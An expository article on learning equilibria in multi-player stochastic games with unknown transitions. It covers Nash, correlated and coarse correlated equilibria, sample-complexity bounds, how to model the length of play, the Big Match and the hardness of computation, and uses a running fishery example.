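# Learning in stochastic games with many players and unknown transitions

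## Stochastic games, equilibria and how samples are counted

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment that their actions affect. At each step the game is in one of a set of states, and all players choose an action at the same time. Their joint choice determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The model reduces to an ordinary repeated game when there is only one state, and to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, when there is only one player. Applications of stochastic games include pricing, advertising, fisheries and game-playing programs.

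Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), which Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes as the first general dynamic model of a game. He studied games with two players whose gains and losses cancel, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance at every step that play stops. Every such game has a value, meaning an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*. Fink later proved that equilibria in such strategies exist for many players with arbitrary rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

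These results establish that an equilibrium exists, but players who do not know the transition probabilities still have to find one from experience. The practical question is how much experience they need, especially when there are many players.

### The model used for learning

Most recent work on this question fixes the number of steps in advance. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these ingredients:

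- m players and S states;
- A_i actions for player i, so that the number of joint actions (one action from each player) is the product A_1 · A_2 · … · A_m;
- H steps, after which play ends;
- a reward r_{i,h}(s, a) between 0 and 1 for player i when the players take joint action a in state s at step h;
- a transition probability P_h(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′.

An episode is one complete play of the game from the start. The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers cooperation, competition and any mixture of the two. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. Most papers treat rewards as fixed numbers rather than random draws. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, remark that this loses no generality, because transitions are harder to learn than rewards.

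### Values and backward induction

A policy tells a player how to act, usually by giving a probability for each action. Once all players have a policy, each state has a value for each player: the total reward that the player can expect from that state and step until the end. Values obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

V_{i,h}(s) = average over joint actions a of [ r_{i,h}(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{i,h+1}(s′) ], with V_{i,H+1} = 0.

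Backward induction starts at the last step, because nothing follows it, and works back to the beginning.

Suppose two boats fish the same bay for two seasons. The bay is either full or empty, and it starts full. In a full bay, a boat earns 0.5 if it fishes lightly and 1 if it fishes heavily, whatever the other boat does. In an empty bay, it earns nothing. After the first season, the bay is still full with probability 1 if both boats fished lightly, 0.8 if exactly one fished heavily, and 0.1 if both did.

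The second season is the last, so if the bay is full, both boats fish heavily and earn 1 each instead of 0.5. A full bay is therefore worth 1 to each boat at the start of that season, and an empty bay is worth 0. In the first season, each boat's expected total is its immediate reward plus the probability that the bay stays full. If both fish lightly, each expects 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If only one fishes heavily, it expects 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the other expects 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. If both fish heavily, each expects 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

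| Total for boat 1, boat 2 | Boat 2 light | Boat 2 heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 light | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.8 |
| Boat 1 heavy | 1.8, 1.3 | 1.1, 1.1 |

The two-season game is now a one-shot game. A boat does better fishing heavily if the other fishes lightly (earning 1.8 rather than 1.5) and lightly if the other fishes heavily (1.3 rather than 1.1). Boats that maximized only their current-season payoff would both fish heavily and end up with 1.1 each.

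With more steps and states, the procedure still solves one small game for each state at the last step, puts the resulting values into the games of the step before, and continues back to the start. Shapley's method for zero-sum games uses this operation. Kalogiannis (2021) shows in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that t rounds of it give the value of the game cut off after t steps.

Backward induction needs the transition probabilities, and errors in them can change the answer. If the boats believed that a heavily fished bay survives with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the lower right entry would be 1.4. Heavy fishing would then look best whatever the other boat did.

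### Policies, with and without memory

A Markov policy chooses an action based only on the current state and step. A stationary policy is a Markov policy that is the same at every step. For example, a boat that fishes lightly in a full bay in the first season and heavily in a full bay in the second is following a Markov policy that is not stationary. A history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier, such as whether the other boat fished heavily last season. A Markov policy for player i is a table of S · H · A_i probabilities, but a history-dependent policy needs probabilities for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

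Policies also differ in how the players randomise. Under a product policy, each player randomises independently. Under a correlated policy, the players share a source of randomness, such as a mediator who draws a joint action and tells each player only their own action. Jin and colleagues allow a single random draw at the start of an episode to coordinate all players across all steps.

V_i(π) is player i's expected total reward from the start when everybody follows π, and π_−i denotes the policies of everybody except player i. A best response to π_−i is a policy π′_i that maximises V_i(π′_i, π_−i). If the other players use Markov policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-player decision problem and always has a Markov best response, as *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes. Backward induction finds one.

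### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy π from which no player gains by deviating alone. For every player i and every alternative policy π′_i,

V_i(π′_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) ≤ 0.

In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, the right-hand side is ε instead of 0, so a player can gain at most ε by deviating.

The first season in the bay has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one boat fishes heavily and the other lightly. In the third, each boat fishes lightly with probability 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 1.38. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that Nash equilibria of the same game can differ in value in this way, which does not happen in two-player zero-sum games. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard outside special classes of games, so many researchers aim for the weaker notions below.

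A correlated equilibrium (CE) does not require players to randomize independently. Suppose the boats agree to let a fair coin decide which of them fishes heavily in the first season while the other fishes lightly. Each expects (1.8 + 1.3)/2 = 1.55, more than the 1.38 of the even-handed Nash equilibrium. Neither wants to disobey, because each knows from the coin what the other will do and does best by doing the opposite.

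The general definition uses a strategy modification φ_i, a rule that takes the history and the action recommended to player i and returns the action that the player takes instead. A joint policy π is an ε-approximate CE if, for every player and every such rule,

V_i(φ_i applied to π) − V_i(π) ≤ ε.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) rules out fewer deviations. The player must decide whether to leave the scheme before hearing any recommendation, and a player who leaves follows a policy of their own that cannot react to the recommendations. The condition is

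V_i(π′_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) ≤ ε

for every player i and every π′_i. This is the inequality for a Nash equilibrium, except that π may now be correlated. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE.

In a one-shot game with two actions per player, CE and CCE coincide, because the only way to disobey a recommendation is to play the other action. With three actions they can differ. Suppose two players choose among A, B and C. Both earn 0.8 if they match on A or match on B. A player who chooses C earns 1 if the other chooses A. All other payoffs are 0. A fair coin flip decides whether both players are told to play A or both are told to play B. Obeying earns 0.8, while committing to an action before hearing the recommendation earns an average of 0.4 for A or B and 0.5 for C, so the scheme is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player told to play A can switch to C and earn 1. A CCE therefore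 ensures that no player gains by committing to an action in advance, but a player may still gain by deviating after hearing the recommendation.

Jin and colleagues measure the error from one fixed starting state, as do Song and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues require it to stay below ε from every possible starting state.

### Regret, and why it leads to a CCE

Learning algorithms do not usually solve these inequalities directly. Many control regret instead, and in a one-shot game, low regret for every player produces a CCE almost by definition.

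Let the players repeat a one-shot game for T rounds, and write a(t) for the joint action in round t and a_−i(t) for the part of it that the others chose. Player i's regret is

Regret_i(T) = max over actions b of Σ_t [ r_i(b, a_−i(t)) − r_i(a(t)) ].

Regret_i(T) measures how much more player i would have earned over T rounds with the best single action, against the actions the others took. Suppose a mediator picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and recommends the joint action from that round. A player who obeys expects the average of r_i(a(t)) over all rounds, while one who commits to an action b in advance expects the average of r_i(b, a_−i(t)). Player i can therefore gain at most Regret_i(T)/T by committing. If this is at most ε for every player, the mediator's scheme is an ε-approximate CCE. The error vanishes as T grows if every player's average regret does.

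Each player only has to keep their own regret low, so the number of joint actions does not matter in this argument. If that regret grows like the square root of A_i · T, its average falls to ε after about A_i/ε² rounds. Independent learners can therefore find a CCE of a one-shot game with a number of samples that depends on the largest A_i rather than on the product of all the A_i. Jin and colleagues start from this result. For a CE, the players need low swap regret, which compares what they earned with what they would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another.

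Learning is harder in games with several steps because a player's action also affects which states follow. Jin and colleagues note that there is no computationally efficient no-regret algorithm for Markov games, and most algorithms for many players try to avoid this problem.

Some papers use the word regret for a different quantity. For two-player zero-sum games, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, define it as the total amount the two players could gain by best responding to each other's policies in each episode, summed over K episodes. The benchmark changes with every episode, so it is more demanding than a single fixed alternative. If the sum grows more slowly than K, a pair of policies drawn at random from those played has a small expected error as a Nash equilibrium. Weaker definitions do not support this conclusion.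 Liu and colleagues make this point about R-max, a 2002 algorithm whose regret guarantee for Markov games does not give a bound for finding a Nash equilibrium.

### What the learner can sample and see

Theorems on sample complexity assume one of two main forms of access to the game. Under episode access, the players play from the start of the game and see only the states they reach. Under simulator access, also known as a generative model, the learner chooses any state, joint action and step and receives a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities.

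A simulator removes two difficulties that Chen and colleagues identify in learning from episodes. Players do not know beforehand which states they can reach or how to reach them, and what they observe depends on their own earlier decisions, which complicates the statistics. In the bay, the boats can discover the survival probability of 0.1 only by both fishing heavily, which usually ruins the second season. A simulator would supply the same draws without ruining a season. Few real systems come with a simulator, so players who can learn only by playing may not be able to achieve a bound proved for one.

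In nearly all of this work every player observes the current state, but the settings also differ in what players see of each other. Liu and colleagues let both players see the opponent's action. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* lets each player see only the states and their own actions and rewards. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call a similar case the minimal-information setting and note that a player in it may not even know that an opponent exists. This restriction rules out methods that require a player to estimate P_h(s′ | s, a), because a player who never sees the joint action does not know which a produced the next state.

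### A running example with ten players

Suppose m = 10 boats share the bay for H = 10 seasons. Each season, the stock of fish is at one of S = 20 levels, and each boat chooses among A_i = 5 levels of fishing. A boat earns at most 1 per season, so at most 10 in total. The permitted error is ε = 1, a tenth of that maximum.

The ten boats have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions. Each joint action has its own distribution over next states at each of 20 stock levels and 10 steps, which makes about 1.95 billion distributions. To sample each one once, a learner needs about 1.95 billion calls to a simulator, or at least 195 million episodes, since each episode samples only ten. One observation gives very little information about a distribution over 20 outcomes, so real estimates need many times more.

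The boats have only 50 individual actions in total, which give 10,000 entries when combined with states and steps. An eleventh boat would add 5 to the 50 but multiply the 1.95 billion by 5. This exponential growth in the number of joint actions is called the curse of multiagents, and Jin and colleagues already consider it prohibitive for ten agents with ten actions each.

### Episodes, samples and the factor H

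One episode of H steps yields H samples, so K episodes yield K · H samples. Song and colleagues count episodes, while Li, Chi and colleagues (2022) count samples in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, where each sample is one call to the simulator. The formulas look alike, so it is easy to overlook this difference when comparing them.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues prove a bound of H^5 · S · max A_i / ε² episodes for learning an ε-approximate CCE, where max A_i is the largest number of actions that any player has. Li and colleagues prove a bound of H^4 · S · ΣA_i / ε² samples, where ΣA_i is the total number of actions over all players. For the ten boats, both formulas give ten million, but each episode has ten steps, so the bound of Jin and colleagues corresponds to 100 million samples. Even in the same unit, the comparison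 is uneven because only Li and colleagues assume a simulator. Lower bounds, which state how much data any algorithm needs in the worst case, can also seem to disagree when their units differ. Jin and colleagues cite one of H^3 · S · max A_i / ε² episodes, and Li and colleagues prove one of H^4 · S · max A_i / ε² samples. These are the same number of steps, since an episode has H steps.

The value of ε depends on how rewards are scaled. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, total reward runs from 0 to H. Rescaling the total to lie between 0 and 1 changes the boats' permitted error from 1 to 0.1. Since the bounds divide by ε², using ε from one convention in the other's formula changes the answer by a factor of H², here 100.

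Letting the transitions change from one step to the next can add a further factor of H, because there are H times as many distributions to learn. For two-player zero-sum games, Li and colleagues quote a bound of H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² samples when play is discounted and the transitions are the same at every step. When play lasts H steps and the transitions may change between steps, the bound they quote has H^4 instead of H^3. If the bay responded to fishing in the same way every season, the ten boats would have about 195 million distributions to learn instead of 1.95 billion.

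## Deciding how to model the length of the game

The bounds so far assume that the players know H, the number of steps in one play, but often they do not. A fishery has no announced last season, and two shops competing on price carry on until one closes. A learner has to assume something about how play ends before choosing an equilibrium or an algorithm, and some assumptions make the problem much harder than others.

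### Length of a play and number of plays

Players may not know how long one play of the game will last or how many plays they can learn from, and these two unknowns are easy to confuse. Ten boats fishing a real bay play once, for an unknown number of seasons. A programmer who trains fishing policies in a computer model can restock the bay and start a new play at any time, but may not know how many plays the project's computing time will allow.

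An unknown number of plays is the easier problem. Some algorithms need the number of episodes K in advance, for example to decide how much to explore. A learner who does not know K can run the algorithm for one episode, restart it for two, then four, and so on, and use the policy from the last run that finished. That run always contains more than a quarter of all episodes so far, so if the error shrinks like 1/√K, restarting at most doubles it.

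If a run with a budget of n episodes has regret of at most C · √n, all the runs together have regret of at most about 3.4 · C · √K, where K is the total number of episodes. Each run also has a small probability of failing. The learner can halve the permitted probability from one run to the next, which keeps the total probability of failure small and adds only logarithmic factors to the bounds.

Restarting does not help with an unknown H, because good play in the first season may depend on how many seasons follow.

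### Fixed and random endings

A fixed H is the simplest model, and backward induction depends on it. The resulting policies can do badly if H is wrong. In the two-season bay, both boats fish heavily in the second season because nothing follows it. If there is a third season, the probability that they have already emptied the bay is 0.9.

Another option is a random ending. After every step, play continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the players do. Step h then takes place with probability γ^(h−1), so a player who would earn r_h at step h expects a total of

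r_1 + γ · r_2 + γ² · r_3 + …

This is the discounted sum that economists use for impatient players, with γ as the discount factor. Random stopping and discounting therefore lead to the same decisions, as long as players care only about their expected total. Shapley's original game had a random ending of this kind. If the players' actions affect when play stops, the model needs an extra state in which play is over and nobody earns anything.

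A play lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. For γ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps, but half of all plays end within 69 steps and about one in a thousand lasts longer than 688. The probability of stopping is the same at every step, so the model fits badly if, say, a fishing licence comes up for renewal every ten years. In that case, the state should include the number of years since the last renewal.

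### Truncating a discounted game

A discounted game has no last step, but late steps carry so little weight that a learner can ignore them. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step L is worth at most

γ^L + γ^(L+1) + … = γ^L / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learner accepts an error of 0.1. Then 0.99^L must be at most 0.001, so the smallest L is 688. The learner can treat the game as one with H = 688 steps, in which the reward at step h is multiplied by γ^(h−1). If nobody can gain more than ε by deviating in this shorter game, nobody can gain more than ε + 0.1 in the full one, however the players act after step 688.

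Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, use the same reduction but stop after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is only 231 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The number is smaller because they multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so its maximum is 1 instead of 100. An error of 0.1 on their scale is therefore an error of 10 in the unscaled sum. To match an unscaled error of 0.1, they need ε = 0.001, which gives 691 steps.

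Learning a long truncated game takes a lot of data. The bound of Jin, Liu and colleagues for learning a CCE grows like H^5, so going from 10 steps to 688 multiplies it by about 1.5 billion if ε stays the same. An algorithm designed for discounting may need less data, since a reward at step 688 has only a thousandth of the weight of a reward at step 1. Choosing ε in proportion to the total reward at stake can also greatly reduce the data needed.

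### Playing well for any sufficient length

Both models still require us to choose a number, either H or γ, but the long-run average does not. It is the limit of a player's expected average reward over T steps as T goes to infinity. Low rewards in the first million steps don't affect this limit, but permanent damage to the bay lowers it.

An infinite average does not by itself ensure good results at any particular finite length. A stronger requirement is that a single strategy should do well in every sufficiently long play. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, defines this for two-player zero-sum games. Player 1 can uniformly guarantee v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy and a length n₀ such that

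player 1's expected average reward over n steps ≥ v − ε

for every n ≥ n₀ and every strategy of the opponent. The strategy must not depend on n. If player 2 can likewise hold player 1 down to v, then v is the uniform value of the game. Players of a game with a uniform value can do well without knowing when play will end, as long as it does not end too soon, as Venel (2018), in *Commutative Stochastic Games*, explains.

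Knowing when the game ends can still increase a player's total payoff. Renault describes a one-player game in which the best policy alternates between two states, then leaves them three or four steps before the end. In any play of at least three steps, this earns exactly one point more in total than alternating throughout. The loss per step from not knowing the end therefore shrinks to zero as plays get longer.

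Mertens and Neyman proved in the early 1980s that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value, assuming both players observe the state. Venel reports a counterexample by Ziliotto for the case where the players see only a public signal. It also has finitely many states and actions, but even the values of the n-step games do not converge as n grows.

### The Big Match: why memory can be necessary

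Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. At each step, player 1 waits or stops, and player 2 chooses left or right at the same time. Player 2 loses what player 1 gains, and player 1's rewards are as follows:

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 0 now, and play goes on | 1 now, and play goes on |
| Player 1 stops | 1 now and at every later step | 0 now and at every later step |

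If both players know that n steps remain, player 1 should stop with probability 1/(n + 1). If player 2 plays left, the expected total is n/(n + 1) from stopping plus n/(n + 1) · (n − 1)/2 from waiting, which equals n/2. The expected total is also n/2 if player 2 plays right. Player 1 can therefore secure an average of 1/2 per step at any known length with a rule that depends only on the number of steps left.

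Player 1 cannot use this rule without knowing n, and no other rule based only on the step number works either. Suppose player 1 stops with probability p_t at step t. If these probabilities sum to infinity, player 2 can always choose right, and player 1 will eventually stop and earn 0 from then on. If the sum is finite, there is a step after which player 1 will almost certainly never stop. Player 2 can choose right until then and left afterwards, so player 1 almost always earns 0. In both cases, player 1's average over a long game is close to 0.

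Blackwell and Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a strategy that remembers what player 2 has done. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen right minus the number of times player 2 has chosen left, and fix a whole number M. Player 1 stops with probability

1 / (m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, player 1 stops with probability 0.01 at the first step. This probability falls to 0.0025 once right leads by ten, because waiting is yielding good payoffs and stopping would be risky. It rises to 0.04 if left leads by five, because waiting is yielding little and stopping is likely to coincide with left. If left leads by nine, player 1 stops for certain.

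Renault proves that this strategy earns an average of at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n) over n steps, whatever player 2 does. For M = 9 and n = 1,000 the guarantee is 0.4455, and a larger M brings it closer to 1/2 in very long plays. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 without any memory by flipping a coin to choose left or right. Player 1 also needs little memory, since the strategy uses only the number m.

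The general strategy of Mertens and Neyman works on a similar principle. At each step, player 1 picks a discount factor and follows a stationary strategy that is optimal for the game with that factor. Player 1 raises the factor after high rewards, to play more patiently, and lowers it after low rewards, to give more weight to immediate rewards. Player 1 needs the transition probabilities to compute the values of the discounted games, so a learner who does not yet know them cannot use this strategy.

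Plays may also need to be very long for the value to come close to its limit. In another game from Renault's tutorial, each player either holds back or acts. Player 1 earns 0 while both hold back, 1 forever once exactly one of them acts, and 0 forever if both act at once. The discounted value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). It approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, but it is only 0.91 for γ = 0.99. To reach 0.99, plays must last about 9,800 steps on average.

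### Learning the long-run average against one opponent

Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, developed an algorithm for long-run average rewards when the transitions are unknown. Their algorithm, UCSG, controls player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game against an arbitrary opponent whose actions it observes. It repeats four steps:

1. Count how often each state and joint action led to each next state.
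2. Form the set of all transition probabilities that are statistically compatible with these counts.
3. Find the game in this set in which player 1 could guarantee the highest average, and compute a stationary policy that nearly guarantees it there.
4. Follow this policy until the number of observations of some state and joint action has doubled, then start again.

The choice in step 3 is deliberately optimistic. Either the policy earns as much as it would in the optimistic game, or play produces observations that correct the estimates.

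Wei and colleagues measure regret as T times the value of the game minus what player 1 earned in T steps. No algorithm can keep this small in every game, because the opponent may be able to trap player 1 in a bad state, and player 1 may enter that state before learning the transitions. Player 1 would then lose a fixed amount at every later step.

They exclude such traps with a condition on the game's diameter D. The weaker version requires that, whatever the opponent does, player 1 has some way to reach any state from any other within D steps on average. The stronger version requires that every pair of stationary policies leads from any state to any other within D steps on average. The Big Match violates both, because neither player can leave once player 1 stops. A shared bay can violate them too, since an opponent who always fishes heavily may keep the stock from ever fully recovering, even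 if it would recover when left alone.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret with A joint actions is at most (D · S² · A · T²)^(1/3) under the weaker condition and D³ · S⁵ · A + D · S · √(A · T) under the stronger one. The second bound grows more slowly with T but starts much higher. For 20 states, 25 joint actions and D = 50, the first bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 500 million steps. The second needs at least 100 trillion steps to guarantee the same average, because the term that does not depend on T is 10 trillion. UCSG also needs T as an input. If T is unknown, restarting with doubled budgets works here even within a single play, because regret is always measured against the same value, whatever the starting state.

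The method does not extend to games with many players and arbitrary rewards. Regret is measured against a benchmark, which in a zero-sum game is the game's value. In the bay, different Nash equilibria give the same boat 1.3, 1.38 or 1.8, so they don't provide a single benchmark. Step 3 also relies on each state having one value that player 1 can secure against any opponent. A boat could treat the nine others as a single opponent who wants to harm it, but it would then learn only what it can secure in the worst case. There would also still be 5^10 joint actions, so the curse of multiagents would remain.

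### Equilibria that last when there are many players

In games that are not zero-sum, the counterpart of the uniform value is a uniform equilibrium payoff, which assigns an average reward v_i to each player i. For every ε > 0, there must be a strategy for each player and a length n₀ such that, whenever the game lasts at least n₀ steps, each player i earns an average reward of at least v_i − ε and could not earn more than v_i + ε by deviating alone.

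For any one known H or γ, a finite game has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies. It is harder to establish whether the same strategies can work for all sufficiently long games. Vieille proved in 2000 that they can in every finite two-player game. For three or more players, the question was still open in July 2026, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026). Such strategies exist for some classes of games with many players, including those in which only one player has a choice in each state.

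*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) covers another class of games, in which all players earn nothing until play ends and then receive a positive payoff. The paper groups the joint actions that keep play going by linking any two that differ in only one player's action. An equilibrium exists if no group consists of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. Every group then contains a situation in which certain players can end play only by changing their actions together. This class is narrow, and the paper describes the general question of whether an equilibrium exists as one of the main open problems in game theory.

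Adding a mediator removes the difficulty. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator sends the players private signals throughout the game, and no player gains by ignoring them. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff of this kind. Their result does not provide a way to learn the signals from experience.

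### Errors in the length and in the transitions

Neyman shows that strategies that work for all long plays still work when players misjudge how much the future matters. He represents how much each player values each step by weights that never increase over time and add up to 1. Averaging over 100 steps gives each of them a weight of 0.01, while discounting with γ = 0.99 gives step t a weight of 0.01 · 0.99^(t−1). The distance between two sets of weights is the largest difference at any single step, which is about 0.006 in this example.

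Neyman proves that if a finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for every ε > 0 there is a finite set of strategy profiles that contains an ε-approximate equilibrium for any choice of weights, even if the weights differ between players. That profile remains an ε-approximate equilibrium, and its payoffs change by at most ε, if every player's weights shift by less than some δ > 0. The converse also holds, so whether games with three or more players always have this robustness depends on the open question above. With extensive-form correlation, every finite game has it, and the mediator's scheme can change gradually as the weights change.

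The theorem shows that a suitable δ exists but does not give its size. The strategies also generally need memory, for the same reason as in the Big Match. Memory is unnecessary in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to the same set of states under every stationary policy.

Players who learn from experience also misestimate the transition probabilities, and these errors are harder to control in long plays. Suppose a boat that fishes lightly earns 0.5 per season while the bay is full, and an empty bay never recovers. If light fishing never empties the bay, the boat averages 0.5 over 10,000 seasons. If it empties the bay with probability 0.001 each season, the average is only about 0.05. Over two seasons, the same error would hardly matter.

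For a fixed H, if every estimated distribution differs from the true one by at most η in the probability it gives to any set of next states, a policy's total reward changes by at most η · H(H − 1)/2, or 45η for ten steps. The bound per step is η(H − 1)/2, which grows linearly with H, so it does not limit the change in reward when the length is unknown.

For two-player zero-sum games, Neyman cites Solan's 2003 proof that the uniform values converge if the estimated transitions converge to the true ones and never give positive probability to an impossible move. This condition excludes the error in the bay. But the strategies behind Solan's result, and the length of play they need, may differ from one estimate to the next. Neyman leaves open whether one pair of strategies can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently close transition probabilities and all sufficiently long plays. A learner would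 need something like this to be sure that a policy computed from good estimates remains good for an unknown length of time.

### Why stationary policies are hard to find

Under random stopping, the number of steps remaining has the same distribution at every step. A play with γ = 0.99 that has lasted 500 steps will last another 100 on average, just like a new one, so it seems natural to look for stationary policies, which ignore the step number. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that such policies are short to write down and that a single player loses nothing by using them. In the running example with 20 stock levels and five actions, a stationary policy for one boat has 100 entries, while a policy that may change at each of 688 steps has 68,800.

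Every finite discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, and therefore a stationary CCE. But Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general one-shot game. Researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists for that problem. The hardness result holds for two players and γ = 1/2. In a one-shot game, by contrast, linear programming finds an exact CCE efficiently.

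Their proof uses turn-based games, in which a single player determines the rewards and the next state at each step. Players have nothing to coordinate at any one step, so a CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues then encode a circuit as a game. Each value in the circuit corresponds to the probability that a player chooses one of two actions in some state, and the rewards induce players to choose probabilities that satisfy the circuit's gates. The circuit contains loops, so the values must be consistent around each loop, and finding such values is PPAD-hard.

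Loops arise because a stationary policy has to be a good response to itself. What a player should do now depends on what everybody will do later, and they will follow the same policy later as now. A policy that can vary with the step avoids these loops because the choice at each step depends only on the choices at later steps.

The difficulty comes from requiring the equilibrium to be stationary, not from long play. With γ = 1/2, a play lasts two steps on average, and truncating it after five steps causes an error of less than 0.1. Backward induction then quickly finds an approximate non-stationary CCE. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford similarly show that in turn-based games, stationary Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute, while dynamic programming finds non-stationary ones in polynomial time if γ is not too close to 1. Their hardness result also implies that stationary CCE are hard to compute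 in general games.

The strength of these results depends on where the equilibrium condition must hold. If no player may gain more than a small constant by deviating from any starting state, the problem is PPAD-hard without further assumptions. If the condition applies only to the game's starting distribution, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/S. For a constant error, they need the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, roughly that satisfying most gates of a circuit is as hard as satisfying all of them. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) still treats this conjecture as an assumption.

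Hardness also arises outside the turn-based construction. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in two-player games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects the transitions, even though a CCE in such a game need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium.

Some special cases are easy. If one player controls the transitions and only the others affect the rewards, the others can solve a one-shot game in each state, and the controller then faces an ordinary single-player problem. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford give a polynomial-time method for turn-based games in which each player earns rewards at only one state, which that player controls, and these rewards all have the same sign. Farina and colleagues note that the games they study become tractable if the players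 use one shared random draw at the start to select a stationary policy for each player. But the draw links the players' actions across states and steps, so their joint policy no longer depends only on the current state.

These hardness results apply even when the transition probabilities are known, so collecting more data does not help. Running an efficient learning algorithm for stationary CCE on a simulation of a known game would solve the hard problem. For discounted games with many players, the practical alternative is to truncate the game and let the policy change from step to step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts the hardness of stationary CCE with two kinds of equilibrium that players can learn using resources that do not grow exponentially with the number of players. V-learning produces policies that depend on the history, while a second algorithm, by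 Daskalakis and colleagues, produces ones that depend only on the state and the step.

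## Choosing an equilibrium that many players can learn

After deciding how to model the end of play, a learner must choose which equilibrium to look for. A Nash equilibrium needs no shared signal, but no known method finds one efficiently in every game. A correlated equilibrium (CE) or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) gives weaker guarantees but is much easier to find, especially with many players.

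Nash equilibria are hard to find for two reasons. Computing one may take too long even when the players know the game exactly. If they don't know the game, they may also need to try an exponential number of joint actions, however fast their computers are. Both problems occur in one-shot games, and therefore in stochastic games, because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state and one step.

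### Computing a Nash equilibrium

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a short program describes a network with 2^k nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and one going out. One known node has only an outgoing arrow, so a path starts there and must end somewhere. The task is to find where this path ends, or either end of any other path. Following the path from the known node always works, but it can take about 2^k steps.

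Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with four or more players is as hard as this problem. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two.

Allowing a small error ε helps somewhat. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with n actions each has an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in which both players use only about (log n)/ε² of their actions. For fixed ε, a computer can check all such combinations in roughly n^(log n) steps. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that no method is much faster if the path problem takes nearly exponential time.

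### Learning a Nash equilibrium from samples

To isolate how much information learners need, researchers assume they have unlimited computing power. In each query, a learner names a joint action and observes every player's exact payoff. If m players have two actions each, 2^m queries reveal the whole game. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that even learners who randomise need a number of queries that grows exponentially with m.

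1. **Turn a function into a game.** Take a continuous function f that maps points with n coordinates between 0 and 1 to points of the same kind. Two groups of n players each choose a point, with one player per coordinate. If the groups choose a and b, player i in the first group earns −(a_i − b_i)² and player i in the second earns −(b_i − f_i(a))². The first group therefore tries to copy b, while the second tries to match f(a). With one coordinate and f(x) = 1 − x/2, both players are satisfied only at 2/3, where f(x) = x. In general, an approximate equilibrium reveals an approximate fixed point of f, and each query reveals only one value of f.
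2. **Hide the fixed point.** An earlier construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis starts with a path along the edges of an n-dimensional cube, which has 2^n corners. It produces a function whose approximate fixed points all lie at the end of the path.
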